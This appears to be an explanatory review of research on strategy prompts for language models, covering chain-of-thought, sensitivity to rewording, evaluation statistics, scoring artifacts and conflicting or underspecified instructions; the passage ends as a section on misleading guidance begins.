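# How human-written strategy prompts fail in language-model reasoning, and why they do not carry over to other tasks

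## What a strategy prompt is and how its effect is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Its developers train it on huge amounts of writing. Users can then adapt it to a task without retraining it by giving it a prompt, which is a text to continue. A prompt usually states a task. It may also include guidance on how to reason about the task, such as steps to follow, rules, a method or solved examples. Text of that kind is a *strategy prompt*. People write strategy prompts because they often work, sometimes very well. But a prompt that raised accuracy on one task, or with one model, may have no effect on accuracy with another, or may lower it.

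Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a simple problem to show the idea. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 of them for lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have now? The shortest strategy prompt for this is one sentence, "Let's think step by step." A longer one might list rules:

1. Write down the starting amount.
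2. Subtract whatever leaves and add whatever arrives, in the order of the story.
3. Check the arithmetic, then give one number.

Another common form is the *worked example* (also called an "exemplar" or "few-shot example"), a solved problem that the prompt writer puts before the new one for the model to imitate. In one example from Wei and colleagues, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, so he gains 6 and ends with 11. The new problem in their illustration asked how many apples a cafeteria had after starting with 23, using 20 and buying 6. The model answered 27 when the example gave only the final answer. When the example included the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

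### How a prompt steers a model

Software joins the strategy prompt and the problem into one text, which the model continues. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) writes this as M(p ∥ x), where M is the model, p is the prompt, x is the problem, and ∥ means that the problem follows the prompt.

A strategy prompt can be as short as "Let's think step by step." *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) put this sentence after the question, as the opening words of the answer. Text that begins this way tends to continue with steps, so the model writes steps. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the rest, so the 3 is already there when the model has to produce the final number of apples. Asking for intermediate steps before the answer is called *chain-of-thought prompting*. Wei and colleagues tested whether the steps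 themselves mattered. They had models write a row of dots instead of reasoning, or give the reasoning after the answer, and both variants did about as well as no reasoning.

A prompt makes some outputs more likely but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. In one of Kojima and colleagues' tests, the added sentence told the model to think step by step but reach an incorrect answer, and the model still got 18.7% of the problems right, about as many as with no strategy prompt. With the usual step-by-step prompt, the model sometimes only rephrased the question, or kept writing past the correct answer and ended on a wrong one. Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* that the model produces its reasoning steps by the same word-by-word prediction as the rest of its text, so the steps may contain errors or justify an answer after the fact.

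### Where the practice came from

Most of the basic forms of strategy prompt date from about eighteen months in 2022 and 2023. Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples by hand, which more than doubled the solve rate of the largest models they tested on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Models much smaller than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gained nothing, and on one-step problems the gain was tiny or negative. Kojima and colleagues then used a single sentence, with no worked examples, to raise an OpenAI model's score from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic word problems.

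Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, extended the idea to tasks in which the model acts, for instance by searching Wikipedia. Their worked examples alternate thoughts, actions and the results of those actions. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, a model given one or two such examples beat systems trained on thousands of tasks by 34 percentage points. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later traced this success to examples that closely resembled the test tasks.

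Self-Refine used three prompts to have one model draft, criticize and revise its answer. Scores rose by about 20 points on average over seven tasks, but by 0.2 points at most in mathematics, where the model rarely found its own mistakes. In 94% of cases there, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) treated a problem as a search through partial solutions, an idea borrowed from research on human problem solving that goes back to the 1950s. It was tested on the Game of 24, in which the player must use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. GPT-4 proposed next moves and rated each as sure, maybe or impossible, and a program kept the best five. With this method GPT-4 solved 74% of 100 games, compared with 4% with chain-of-thought prompting. Much of the strategy was now in the program that called the model rather than in the prompt.

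In late 2024 developers began training models to reason at length before answering, whether or not the prompt asks for it. These are called *reasoning models*. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which the company had trained to produce a long chain of thought before replying. It did this with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful outputs. A few months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described another reasoning model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

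The advice to users changed accordingly. The Decoder reported that OpenAI told them to avoid "think step by step" with its reasoning models and to give only high-level guidance. In its guide for the later GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends describing the outcome and leaving out step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters". The exact path matters for many of the things people want from these systems, and people still write rules and procedures for them. Without a strategy prompt, a model in 2022 usually answered with no visible reasoning, whereas a reasoning model works through the problem anyway. A human method therefore helps a reasoning model only if it improves on the one the model would have used.

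### Four defects

Strategy prompts can be faulty in their wording, their content, the habits they carry over from their authors, or their reach.

*Unclear or conflicting wording*, such as "Show all your working and answer in one line", means the model has to infer what the prompt's author meant. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects faults of this kind from research papers and AI companies' guidelines. According to the paper, a model given incompatible instructions may favour one or produce a muddled response that tries to satisfy both.

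*Misleading content* steers the model's reasoning in the wrong direction. The instruction "Count the apples used for lunch as still in stock" would change the answer to the cafeteria problem from 9 apples to 29. Even true content can lower accuracy. When Kojima and colleagues opened the model's answers with "By using the fact that the earth is round," its accuracy on arithmetic fell to 9.3%, about half its accuracy without the phrase.

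A *hidden bias from how the expert works* is harder to see, because nothing in the prompt looks wrong. A mathematician who goes straight from a story to an equation may write "Give the equation, then the answer." In their chain-of-thought paper, Wei and colleagues tried worked examples in that style. The examples helped on problems of one or two steps but did little for GSM8K, whose stories are too complicated to translate directly into an equation. Personal habits get into prompts easily. Yao and colleagues, for example, listed as an advantage of ReAct that annotators "just type down their thoughts". It is unclear how much harm this does. When three members of the chain-of-thought team each wrote out the reasoning for the same examples, the scores varied, but every version beat the baseline by a wide margin.

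A *scope narrower than its author thought* becomes apparent only when the task changes. The three rules for the apples suit any story about goods coming in and going out, but they are useless for another problem that Wei and colleagues used, which asks how many keystrokes it takes to type the numbers from 1 to 500. That problem has no starting amount to write down, and nothing leaves. The defects overlap, as in the mathematician's equation, which comes from a bias and results in a narrow scope.

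### Worse than what?

Whether a prompt degrades performance depends on what it is compared with. The most basic baseline is *direct solving*, in which the same model attempts the same problem with no strategy prompt. A prompt may also do worse than another wording of the same advice, or worse on one task than on another. Kojima and colleagues' results on MultiArith, all with one model, show how much the conclusion can vary with the comparison.

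| Strategy prompt | Accuracy | Points against direct solving | Points against "Let's think step by step." |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct solving) | 17.7% | – | −61.0 |
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% | +61.0 | – |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% | +39.8 | −21.2 |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% | +1.1 | −59.9 |
| Worked examples from arithmetic | 88.2% | +70.5 | +9.5 |
| Worked examples from a commonsense quiz | 27.0% | +9.3 | −51.7 |

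"Let's think" does very well compared with direct solving but poorly compared with the full sentence, which has three more words and scores 21 points higher. Examples from the commonsense quiz helped a little compared with direct solving, but scored 61 points lower than examples from the right subject.

That last comparison concerns *transfer*, which is whether a prompt that helped on one task or model also helps on another. A prompt can transfer to a new task but not a new model, or the reverse. When the task changes, the form of the answer seems to matter as well as the subject. On AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra questions that are multiple-choice like the commonsense quiz, the model scored 31.9% with the same borrowed examples, compared with 39.0% with matching ones and 22.4% when solving directly. "Let's think step by step" transferred well from OpenAI's model to Google's largest PaLM, raising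 its score on MultiArith from 25.5% to 66.1%.

Scores for direct solving can also vary with the wording of the prompt, because even a bare question needs some request for an answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Kojima and colleagues' model scored 12.7% under direct solving with one phrase for requesting the answer and 54.3% with another. Step-by-step prompting scored 42 points higher than direct solving in the first case and 2 points lower in the second. Since 12.7% is far below the 50% expected from random guessing, most of the 42-point gain probably came from getting the model to give a usable yes or no, and little of it from better reasoning.

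### Telling a change from chance

Every accuracy figure comes from a limited set of questions, and another equally good set would have given a slightly different figure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formula for this variation. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70% accuracy on 200 questions, that is √(0.7 × 0.3/200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so a measured 70% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 64% to 76%.

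Suppose someone tests two prompts, each on its own 200 questions, and they score 70% and 74%. Both scores have sampling error, and the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 4.5 points. The gap would have to reach roughly 9 points to pass the conventional test for statistical significance. Two equally good prompts would show a gap of 4 points or more over a third of the time. Establishing a 4-point difference this way takes about 1,000 questions per prompt.

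Comparing two prompts takes fewer questions when both are tested on the same set. Some questions are hard under any prompt, and on a shared set their difficulty cancels out, so the comparison depends only on the questions where the outcomes differ. The same average gain can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many answers changed in each direction. If the second prompt corrects 10 answers and spoils 2 on a set of 200 questions, it gains 4 points. Equally good prompts would produce a split at least that lopsided only about 4% of the time. If the second prompt instead corrected 34 answers and spoiled 26, it would also gain 4 points, but luck could easily explain the difference.

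Models also add noise, because most systems pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can give a different answer on a second run. *evalci* (2026) notes that two runs of one model can therefore differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates how large a difference between models must be to be distinguishable from noise on a coding test of 164 questions, for models near 50% accuracy. The threshold was 11 percentage points when the models answered separate questions, 8 points when they answered the same questions, and only 2 to 4 points when the tester also averaged repeated answers.

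Most tests of strategy prompts are small enough that chance can affect which prompt scores best. *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models* (Hebenstreit et al., 2024) compared nine strategy prompts with direct solving on 198 questions, using a score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With GPT-4, the best prompt, a longer version of "Let's think step by step", scored 0.83, the original sentence scored 0.80 and direct solving scored 0.71. The 95% intervals extend about 0.07 on each side, so these results give no reason to prefer the longer wording to the original. The best prompt's lead over direct solving is less likely to be due to chance, though the winner among nine candidates will usually look somewhat better than it is.

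A test that rewords each of 20 questions ten ways has fewer than 200 independent questions, because a model that fails one version of a question will tend to fail the others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats each question and its paraphrases as a single unit. On a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error.

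## Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning

If a strategy prompt works because of its advice, the same advice in other words should work about as well. But in 2022, "Let's think" scored 21 points lower on MultiArith than "Let's think step by step." *Prompt sensitivity* is how much a model's results change when a prompt's wording or format changes but its meaning does not. High sensitivity would undermine many findings about strategy prompts, since an apparent gain from a method could come from the particular phrasing tested.

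In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of prompts, such as colons, spaces and capital letters, which changed one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and found that the ranking of models often depended on the wording. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of one version of Flan-T5 by 28% on average and raised that of a larger version by 46%.

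Most of the later tests reword the question but not the instructions. They measure how much a model's answers depend on surface wording, which is indirect evidence about strategy prompts.

### Fifteen ways to disturb a question

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, took existing test questions and made fifteen kinds of change that leave the right answer as it was. The changes fall into four types:

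- *Word manipulation* adds typos or stray spaces, deletes small words such as "of", and splits or merges words.
- *Prompt padding* puts a row of spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the text.
- *Prompt augmentation* adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- *Paraphrasing* swaps words, rearranges sentences or rewrites the question freely. GPT-4o wrote these versions.

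A change counts as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 examples of the four riskiest changes and found only five failures, such as changes that damaged a phrase like "greater than". Heavy changes can still meet this standard. By default, each word has a 50% chance of being picked for typos, a higher rate than most people produce even when typing in a hurry.

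The team tested GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5, and six open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The questions came from six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (school and professional subjects), ARC (grade-school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA, and GPQA (graduate-level science). The table shows each model's average accuracy on the unchanged questions and how many points it lost under the most damaging change of each type.

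| Model | Unchanged | Word manipulation | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

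Garbled words hurt every model by a similar amount, regardless of size. Padding badly hurt some open-weight models but did little harm to the commercial ones. Paraphrasing, which is closest to a second person writing the same prompt, lowered scores by at most 1.2 points for every model except GPT-5, and the smallest Llama did slightly better on the paraphrases than on the originals. Romanou and colleagues caution that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language.

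The changes could also damage an answer without affecting the reasoning behind it. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, word manipulation cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied broken words from the prompt into its code, writing "numbe r" instead of "number", so the programs no longer ran.

### Separating wording from difficulty

An average can hide changes in individual answers. To count those, Romanou and colleagues record a 1 for every right answer and a 0 for every wrong one, for each question in each wording, and split the variance of these results into two parts:

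Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

Here Y is the result, D the question, P the wording and E an average. The first part is the variance of the questions' average results, with each average taken over all of a question's wordings. It is large when some questions are reliably easy and others reliably hard. The second part is the variance of each question's results across its wordings, averaged over the questions. It is large when the model gets the same question right in one wording and wrong in another.

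Suppose a model answers four questions in three wordings each.

| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Average | Variance across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | | |

Half of the twelve answers are right, so the total variance is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The four averages lie 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2 away from the overall average of 1/2. The mean of the squared distances, 5/36, is the part of the variance due to difficulty. The mean of the last column, 1/9 or 4/36, is the part due to wording. The two parts add up to 9/36, or 1/4. Wording accounts for 4/9 of the variance, about 44%, even though the model scores 50% whichever wording the tester picks.

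In the real data, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. A high share can come from an easy test rather than from greater sensitivity to wording. If the model in the example had also got question 4 right in every wording, still only the same two questions would be unstable, but the share due to wording would rise to 59%, because the questions would differ less in difficulty. Guessing can also produce a high share, since a model that guesses will be right in some wordings and wrong in others. Each model answered each version only once, so any randomness in its answers counts as sensitivity to wording, and Romanou and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper bounds.

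### Changes in the ranking of models

Rewording a prompt lowers some models' scores more than others', so it can change how the models rank. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each change, and a single change altered the order in 63% of cases.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how much the order moved. It is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. With six models, a swap between two neighbours gives 0.94 and two such swaps give 0.89. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation produced average correlations of 0.88 to 0.91, typically equivalent to one or two swaps. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks produced 0.63 to 0.67, about the result if the top model falls to fourth place and the rest keep their order.

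Chance could explain some of this movement, because several of the models were only two or three points apart to begin with. The effect of quotation marks is too large to explain that way. Qwen3-8B normally beat the smaller Qwen3-4B by about 3 points, but trailed it by more than 6 when the question was in quotation marks.

### Whether reasoning helps

Chain-of-thought prompting only slightly reduced the effect of odd wording on Claude Opus 4.5, even though it gives a model a chance to restate the question in its own terms. Romanou and colleagues tested the model on prompts with typos, deleted small words and extra spaces. These changes lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% without chain-of-thought prompting and from 93.0% to 90.6% with it. The loss was therefore 2.38 points instead of 2.79, a difference that is statistically significant over almost 250,000 answers but of little practical use.

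To find out why, Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 grade the written reasoning from 0 to 100, ignoring whether the answer was correct. Grades were about 2 points lower when the question had been garbled, and higher grades went with correct answers on all six benchmarks. They conclude that reasoning protects against a garbled question mainly when the garbling has not also damaged the reasoning. The data fit that conclusion, but a hard question could also produce both poor reasoning and a wrong answer without one causing the other.

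Models trained to reason seem much less dependent on how a prompt is worded. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts. The first asked for the answer. The second was a strategy prompt that told the model to act as an expert instructor, identify premises and conclusions, then eliminate each wrong option with explicit reasoning. The third asked for only a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. Scores this high could not rise much, but a worse prompt could still have lowered them. Two small models that scored around 60% also moved by no more than 1.5 points.

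Rewording the problem itself still affects models that reason. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Qwen3-32B's score fell by nearly the same amount with its thinking mode (from 95.4% to 90.5%) as without it (from 94.2% to 88.9%). For a different task, scoring a robot's behaviour against a written instruction, *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to paraphrase and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive.

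Some recent models have been steadier on questions of judgment. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable shift in four models' choices across 262 paraphrased dilemmas. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models each kept their verdict on at least nine of ten reworded pairs, with or without thinking, though ten pairs are enough to detect only the largest effects.

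### Stable averages and unstable answers

The four-question example, where accuracy stays at 50% while half of the questions change outcome, exaggerates what happens in practice. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems. Paraphrasing usually changed average accuracy by 0 to 5 points, but up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong. On GSM8K, they compared GPT-3.5's answer to each original problem with its most frequent answer across all the wordings. The two differed on 12.7% of problems, while accuracy rose by 1.5 points. Random sampling did not cause these differences, because the models' settings made their output deterministic.

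In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report the same instability as a range. They took 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard (harder mathematics problems). One model reworded each problem, and another discarded the rewordings that changed the answer, leaving about 20 per problem on average. Eight open-weight models then answered every version. The *reported* accuracy is the usual score on the original wording. The *worst* accuracy counts a problem only if the model got every version right, and the *best* counts it if the model got at least one right.

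| Model and benchmark | Worst | Reported | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, GSM8K | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GSM8K | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 18.8% | 82.6% | 97.4% |
| Phi-4, MATH-Hard | 15.2% | 58.8% | 83.6% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-Hard | 0.0% | 9.0% | 46.6% |

The gap between the worst and best scores averaged 74.7 points across all models and benchmarks. This overstates the effect of any single choice of wording, because the worst score combines the least favorable wording of every problem. No one choice would bring Phi-4 down to 38%. Testing more wordings can lower the worst score but never raise it. If a model had an independent 95% chance of solving each of 20 versions of a problem, it would solve all 20 only 36% of the time. Thakur and colleagues found that a single rewording exposed only 30% of the problems whose outcome changed somewhere in the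 full set, while five exposed 74%.

They also conclude that the best models depend most on wording, since models that score above 60% lose more correct answers than they gain when a prompt is reworded. This is partly because a model that gets 95 out of 100 problems right has 95 correct answers to lose and can gain only 5.

Some rewordings did much more harm than others. Adding white space made 11.7% of previously correct answers wrong. Turning a problem into a series of smaller explicit questions did the same to 48.9%, the most of any of the 32 changes, and the order was largely the same across models. The 48.9% figure is striking because breaking a problem into smaller questions is common advice, but faulty rewordings may explain part of it. The paper's example is a problem about the total thickness of four books, and the abridged rewording in print contains only questions, without the measurements.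 Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information. If the full version also lacked the measurements, Phi-4 was right and the check on the rewording had failed.

Automatic checks sometimes pass paraphrases that people reject. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared its own filters for machine-written paraphrases with human judgments. Among the paraphrases that passed the filter, people accepted only 42.6% of those meant to switch between active and passive voice, compared with 92.6% of those meant to change formality. Thakur and colleagues had no human check. When they used other models to write, validate and judge, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong in at least one rewording fell from 45.9% to between 34% and 36%.

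A smaller study, *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025), measured how much accuracy falls after a single paraphrase. It used about 300 questions from each of the easy and hard parts of ARC. Two models with 7 billion parameters took turns, one rewording the questions and the other answering them. Accuracy fell in all four comparisons, by 6 to 10 percentage points. Chance could explain the smallest drop, but it is unlikely to explain four drops in the same direction. Navarro Carranza suggests that the models may have memorized some of the original questions, and also found that some paraphrases had added or lost information.

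### The case that the scoring is at fault

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from how tests score answers. Many tests either look for a fixed pattern of text or count the answer option the model rates most probable as its choice, whatever the model would have written. A new wording may lead the model to give the same correct answer in a different form, which the scorer then marks wrong. Developers also train models on instructions in many styles, so extreme sensitivity to phrasing would be surprising.

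To test this, they wrote 12 templates that varied the instructions, the option labels and the way they asked for an answer, and gave them to seven models on six benchmarks. They scored the results first by the usual rigid methods and then with another model as judge, which decided whether each response meant the same as the correct answer. On the hard part of ARC, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.005 under the judge. The average rank correlation between templates for the four open-weight models rose from 0.30 under rigid scoring to 0.92 under the judge.

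Mathematics provided a useful control because the rigid scorer there recognized equivalent expressions. Its rankings were as stable as the judge's. The wording of a judge's prompt also matters, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines how much. But a second judge from another company gave nearly identical results on ARC, and human annotators largely agreed with the verdicts.

In the human check, annotators marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Hua and colleagues present the result as evidence of stability because the outcome was the same under every template for 73% of questions. But the other 27% were marked right under some templates and wrong under others, even with people doing the scoring. On GPQA the figure was 48%. Better scoring removes most of the variation in average scores but leaves a good deal in individual answers, much as Faghih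 and colleagues found.

The argument applies most directly to the early results. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored models by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact text match on many tasks, so the largest swings in their scores are poor evidence of how well the models reasoned. The argument also applies to the ARC paraphrase test, which required answers in a strict format. Navarro Carranza acknowledges that this requirement seemed to cause some errors.

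Some results in *Brittlebench* are also hard to explain unless its scorer, which accepts only a letter inside a special tag, missed answers. When the prompt contained worked examples, putting quotation marks around the text lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 33.1% to 10.7%, far below what guessing would score on questions with four or five options. A model that misunderstood the questions should still do about as well as guessing, so many of its responses probably had no usable tag. On GSM8K, Romanou and colleagues recorded 65.1% for Qwen3-32B before any change and 20.5% with padding. Faghih and colleagues measured 94.2% for the same model on the original wording. This 29-point gap on unchanged problems suggests that Romanou and colleagues' set-up was losing correct answers even before padding was added. The padding results, and the large ranking changes that came with them, therefore deserve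 less weight than the rest.

Answers the scorer missed explain less of the damage from typos, which was similar for strong and weak models. They also don't explain the collapse in HumanEval scores, because broken code fails under any scorer. Plain paraphrases barely changed most models' scores in *Brittlebench*, so there is little effect to explain.

The objection about scoring does not apply to *The Wording Effect*, because a model judged its answers by meaning and accepted "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" alike. However, its rewordings were unverified, and the baseline for at least one model is suspicious. Thakur and colleagues recorded 48.0% for Qwen3-8B on the original GSM8K problems, while Faghih and colleagues recorded 93.2%, although the two papers' scores for two other models differed by less than 4 points. The results of Faghih and colleagues are the hardest to attribute to scoring,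 because they treated equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. Human annotators also confirmed that nearly all the paraphrases they checked had the same meaning as the originals.

### Rewording the advice

The templates of Hua and colleagues are closer to a strategy prompt than a reworded question is, because they vary the instructions given to the model. But they are short and contain no method. *KairosAgent* (2026) tests an actual procedure, a prompt that tells the model in a forecasting system how to use its analysis tools. Rewording that procedure while keeping its instructions changed accuracy by +0.17 points on climate data, −1.95 on energy and +1.71 on traffic.

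This result comes from one system, and the instructions were presumably clear to begin with. Conflicting or misleading instructions are a different problem because their meaning is at fault. Still, the result agrees with the better-scored tests of short instructions, where rewording clear advice tends to change recent models' average scores by a couple of points or less. A 2-point gain from a strategy prompt tested in only one wording is therefore no larger than the change that rephrasing might produce.

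## Unclear, conflicting and misleading instructions

A prompt can also fail because of what it tells the model to do, regardless of its wording. It may omit something its author wanted, contain two rules that the model can't both follow, or give wrong advice. Omissions make results unstable, and conflicts seem to harm performance most in models that follow instructions closely. The effects of wrong advice are harder to explain, because it did no measurable harm in some experiments and a great deal in others.

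### Requirements left unstated

Every prompt leaves things out, because its author expects the model to fill in the obvious. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls a prompt *underspecified* when it omits an essential requirement, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. Its example is a travel adviser whose prompt requires personalized itineraries in a friendly tone and rules out handling bookings, but doesn't cover visas or weather. When a user asks for a week in China in July, the model may or may not mention them.

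To find out how often models meet such requirements anyway, they collected 20 of them for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Some came from published prompts and others from GPT-4o's suggestions about what could go wrong, and human annotators picked the ones they thought important. Each test prompt stated ten of the 20, in rotating combinations, so every requirement was stated in some prompts and left out of others. Scripts and a model judge checked the outputs, and the judge agreed with people 95.6% of the time.

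When a requirement was left out of the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini (a small OpenAI reasoning model) met it less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average. But in 41.1% of cases, the model still met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning about bad weather. It was 65.2% for requirements from developers' existing prompts, so much of what developers write down seems to be redundant. Developers can more easily forget the conditions that do need stating, because these come up rarely.

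Models also met unstated requirements less consistently than stated ones. Across different prompts, the rate at which a model met an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice the figure for stated ones. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, this rate fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost double the share for stated ones. After one minor update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. A prompt can therefore seem complete only because one model's default behaviour fills its gaps, and then fail on the next model.

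Stating every requirement in the prompt did not solve the problem, because the models followed requirements less reliably when given many at once. On average, they met a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time. With 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. Some requirements interfered with each other, but compliance with others fell without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's compliance with an instruction to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3 percentage points. A search program that tried different combinations of requirements and kept the best raised Llama's average compliance by 3.8 percentage points. It also made the prompts over 40% shorter, mostly by dropping requirements that the model met by default.

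These requirements describe what an answer should contain, not how to reason, so they are indirect evidence about strategy prompts. The models are also old. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification where they would have made assumptions. OpenAI says the newer GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. Unclear instructions can therefore now cause a delay, which is easier to notice than an unstated assumption.

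### Two rules that no action satisfies

OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* (Kotha, Lee and Zakariasson, 2025) discusses a prompt for "CareFlow Assistant", a program that schedules patients for a healthcare startup. One rule forbids the model from scheduling an appointment unless the chart records the patient's explicit consent. Another tells it, in the most urgent cases, to assign the earliest same-day slot without contacting the patient. Each rule sounds sensible by itself, so someone checking the prompt line by line could easily miss the conflict.

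The rules conflict only for certain patients, such as one who reports urgent symptoms and has no record of consent in the chart. The consent rule allows the model to contact this patient or wait, but not to book, while the urgency rule requires it to book before any contact. Whatever the model does first breaks a rule. If the patient has already consented, both rules allow booking and the prompt works, so a test on routine cases would miss the problem.

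When two instructions conflict, a model that follows instructions loosely will follow one of them and finish the task, though it may choose badly. According to Kotha and colleagues, GPT-5 uses up its reasoning trying to reconcile them, even when that is impossible, instead of picking one at random. They therefore warn that contradictory or vague prompts can do more damage to GPT-5 than to other models. They give no figures for the damage, but they report that several early users got much better results after removing contradictions they found in their own prompts.

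The CareFlow prompt also required the model to look up the patient's profile before taking any other action, which conflicted with the rule that it tell the patient to call 911 immediately in an emergency. Kotha and colleagues solved this by adding an exception that tells the model to skip the lookup in an emergency. Their repair of the consent rule is less convincing. The new version tells the model to assign the slot after informing the patient, but informing patients is not the same as getting and recording their explicit consent, so a model that follows the rules literally could still be unable to proceed.

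Yang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much conflicts between requirements matter. When they controlled for these conflicts, their models followed stated requirements very consistently, with a standard deviation across prompts of 0.8 points, compared with 7.9 points for unstated requirements.

Instructions are more likely to conflict when a model gets them from several places. An *agent*, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, may combine a user's request with a project's general instructions and one or more *skill files*, which are stored procedures for particular kinds of work. Different people often write these without seeing each other's text, but one company's prompts can also conflict, as those of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code did. GPT-6 Astra follows long instructions better than its predecessors, but OpenAI warns that it can also be more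 sensitive to the contents of its context. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill file may make the model pause and stop work early.

OpenAI suggests saying which instruction takes precedence, and supplies wording that puts the user's explicit instructions above those in a skill file. That wording resolves conflicts between sources, but it would not have helped CareFlow, where both rules came from the same prompt and only someone who knew the clinic's priorities could choose between them.

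### Wrong guidance that did little harm

Several early experiments found that misleading instructions made surprisingly little difference, even though they tell the model to do the wrong thing.

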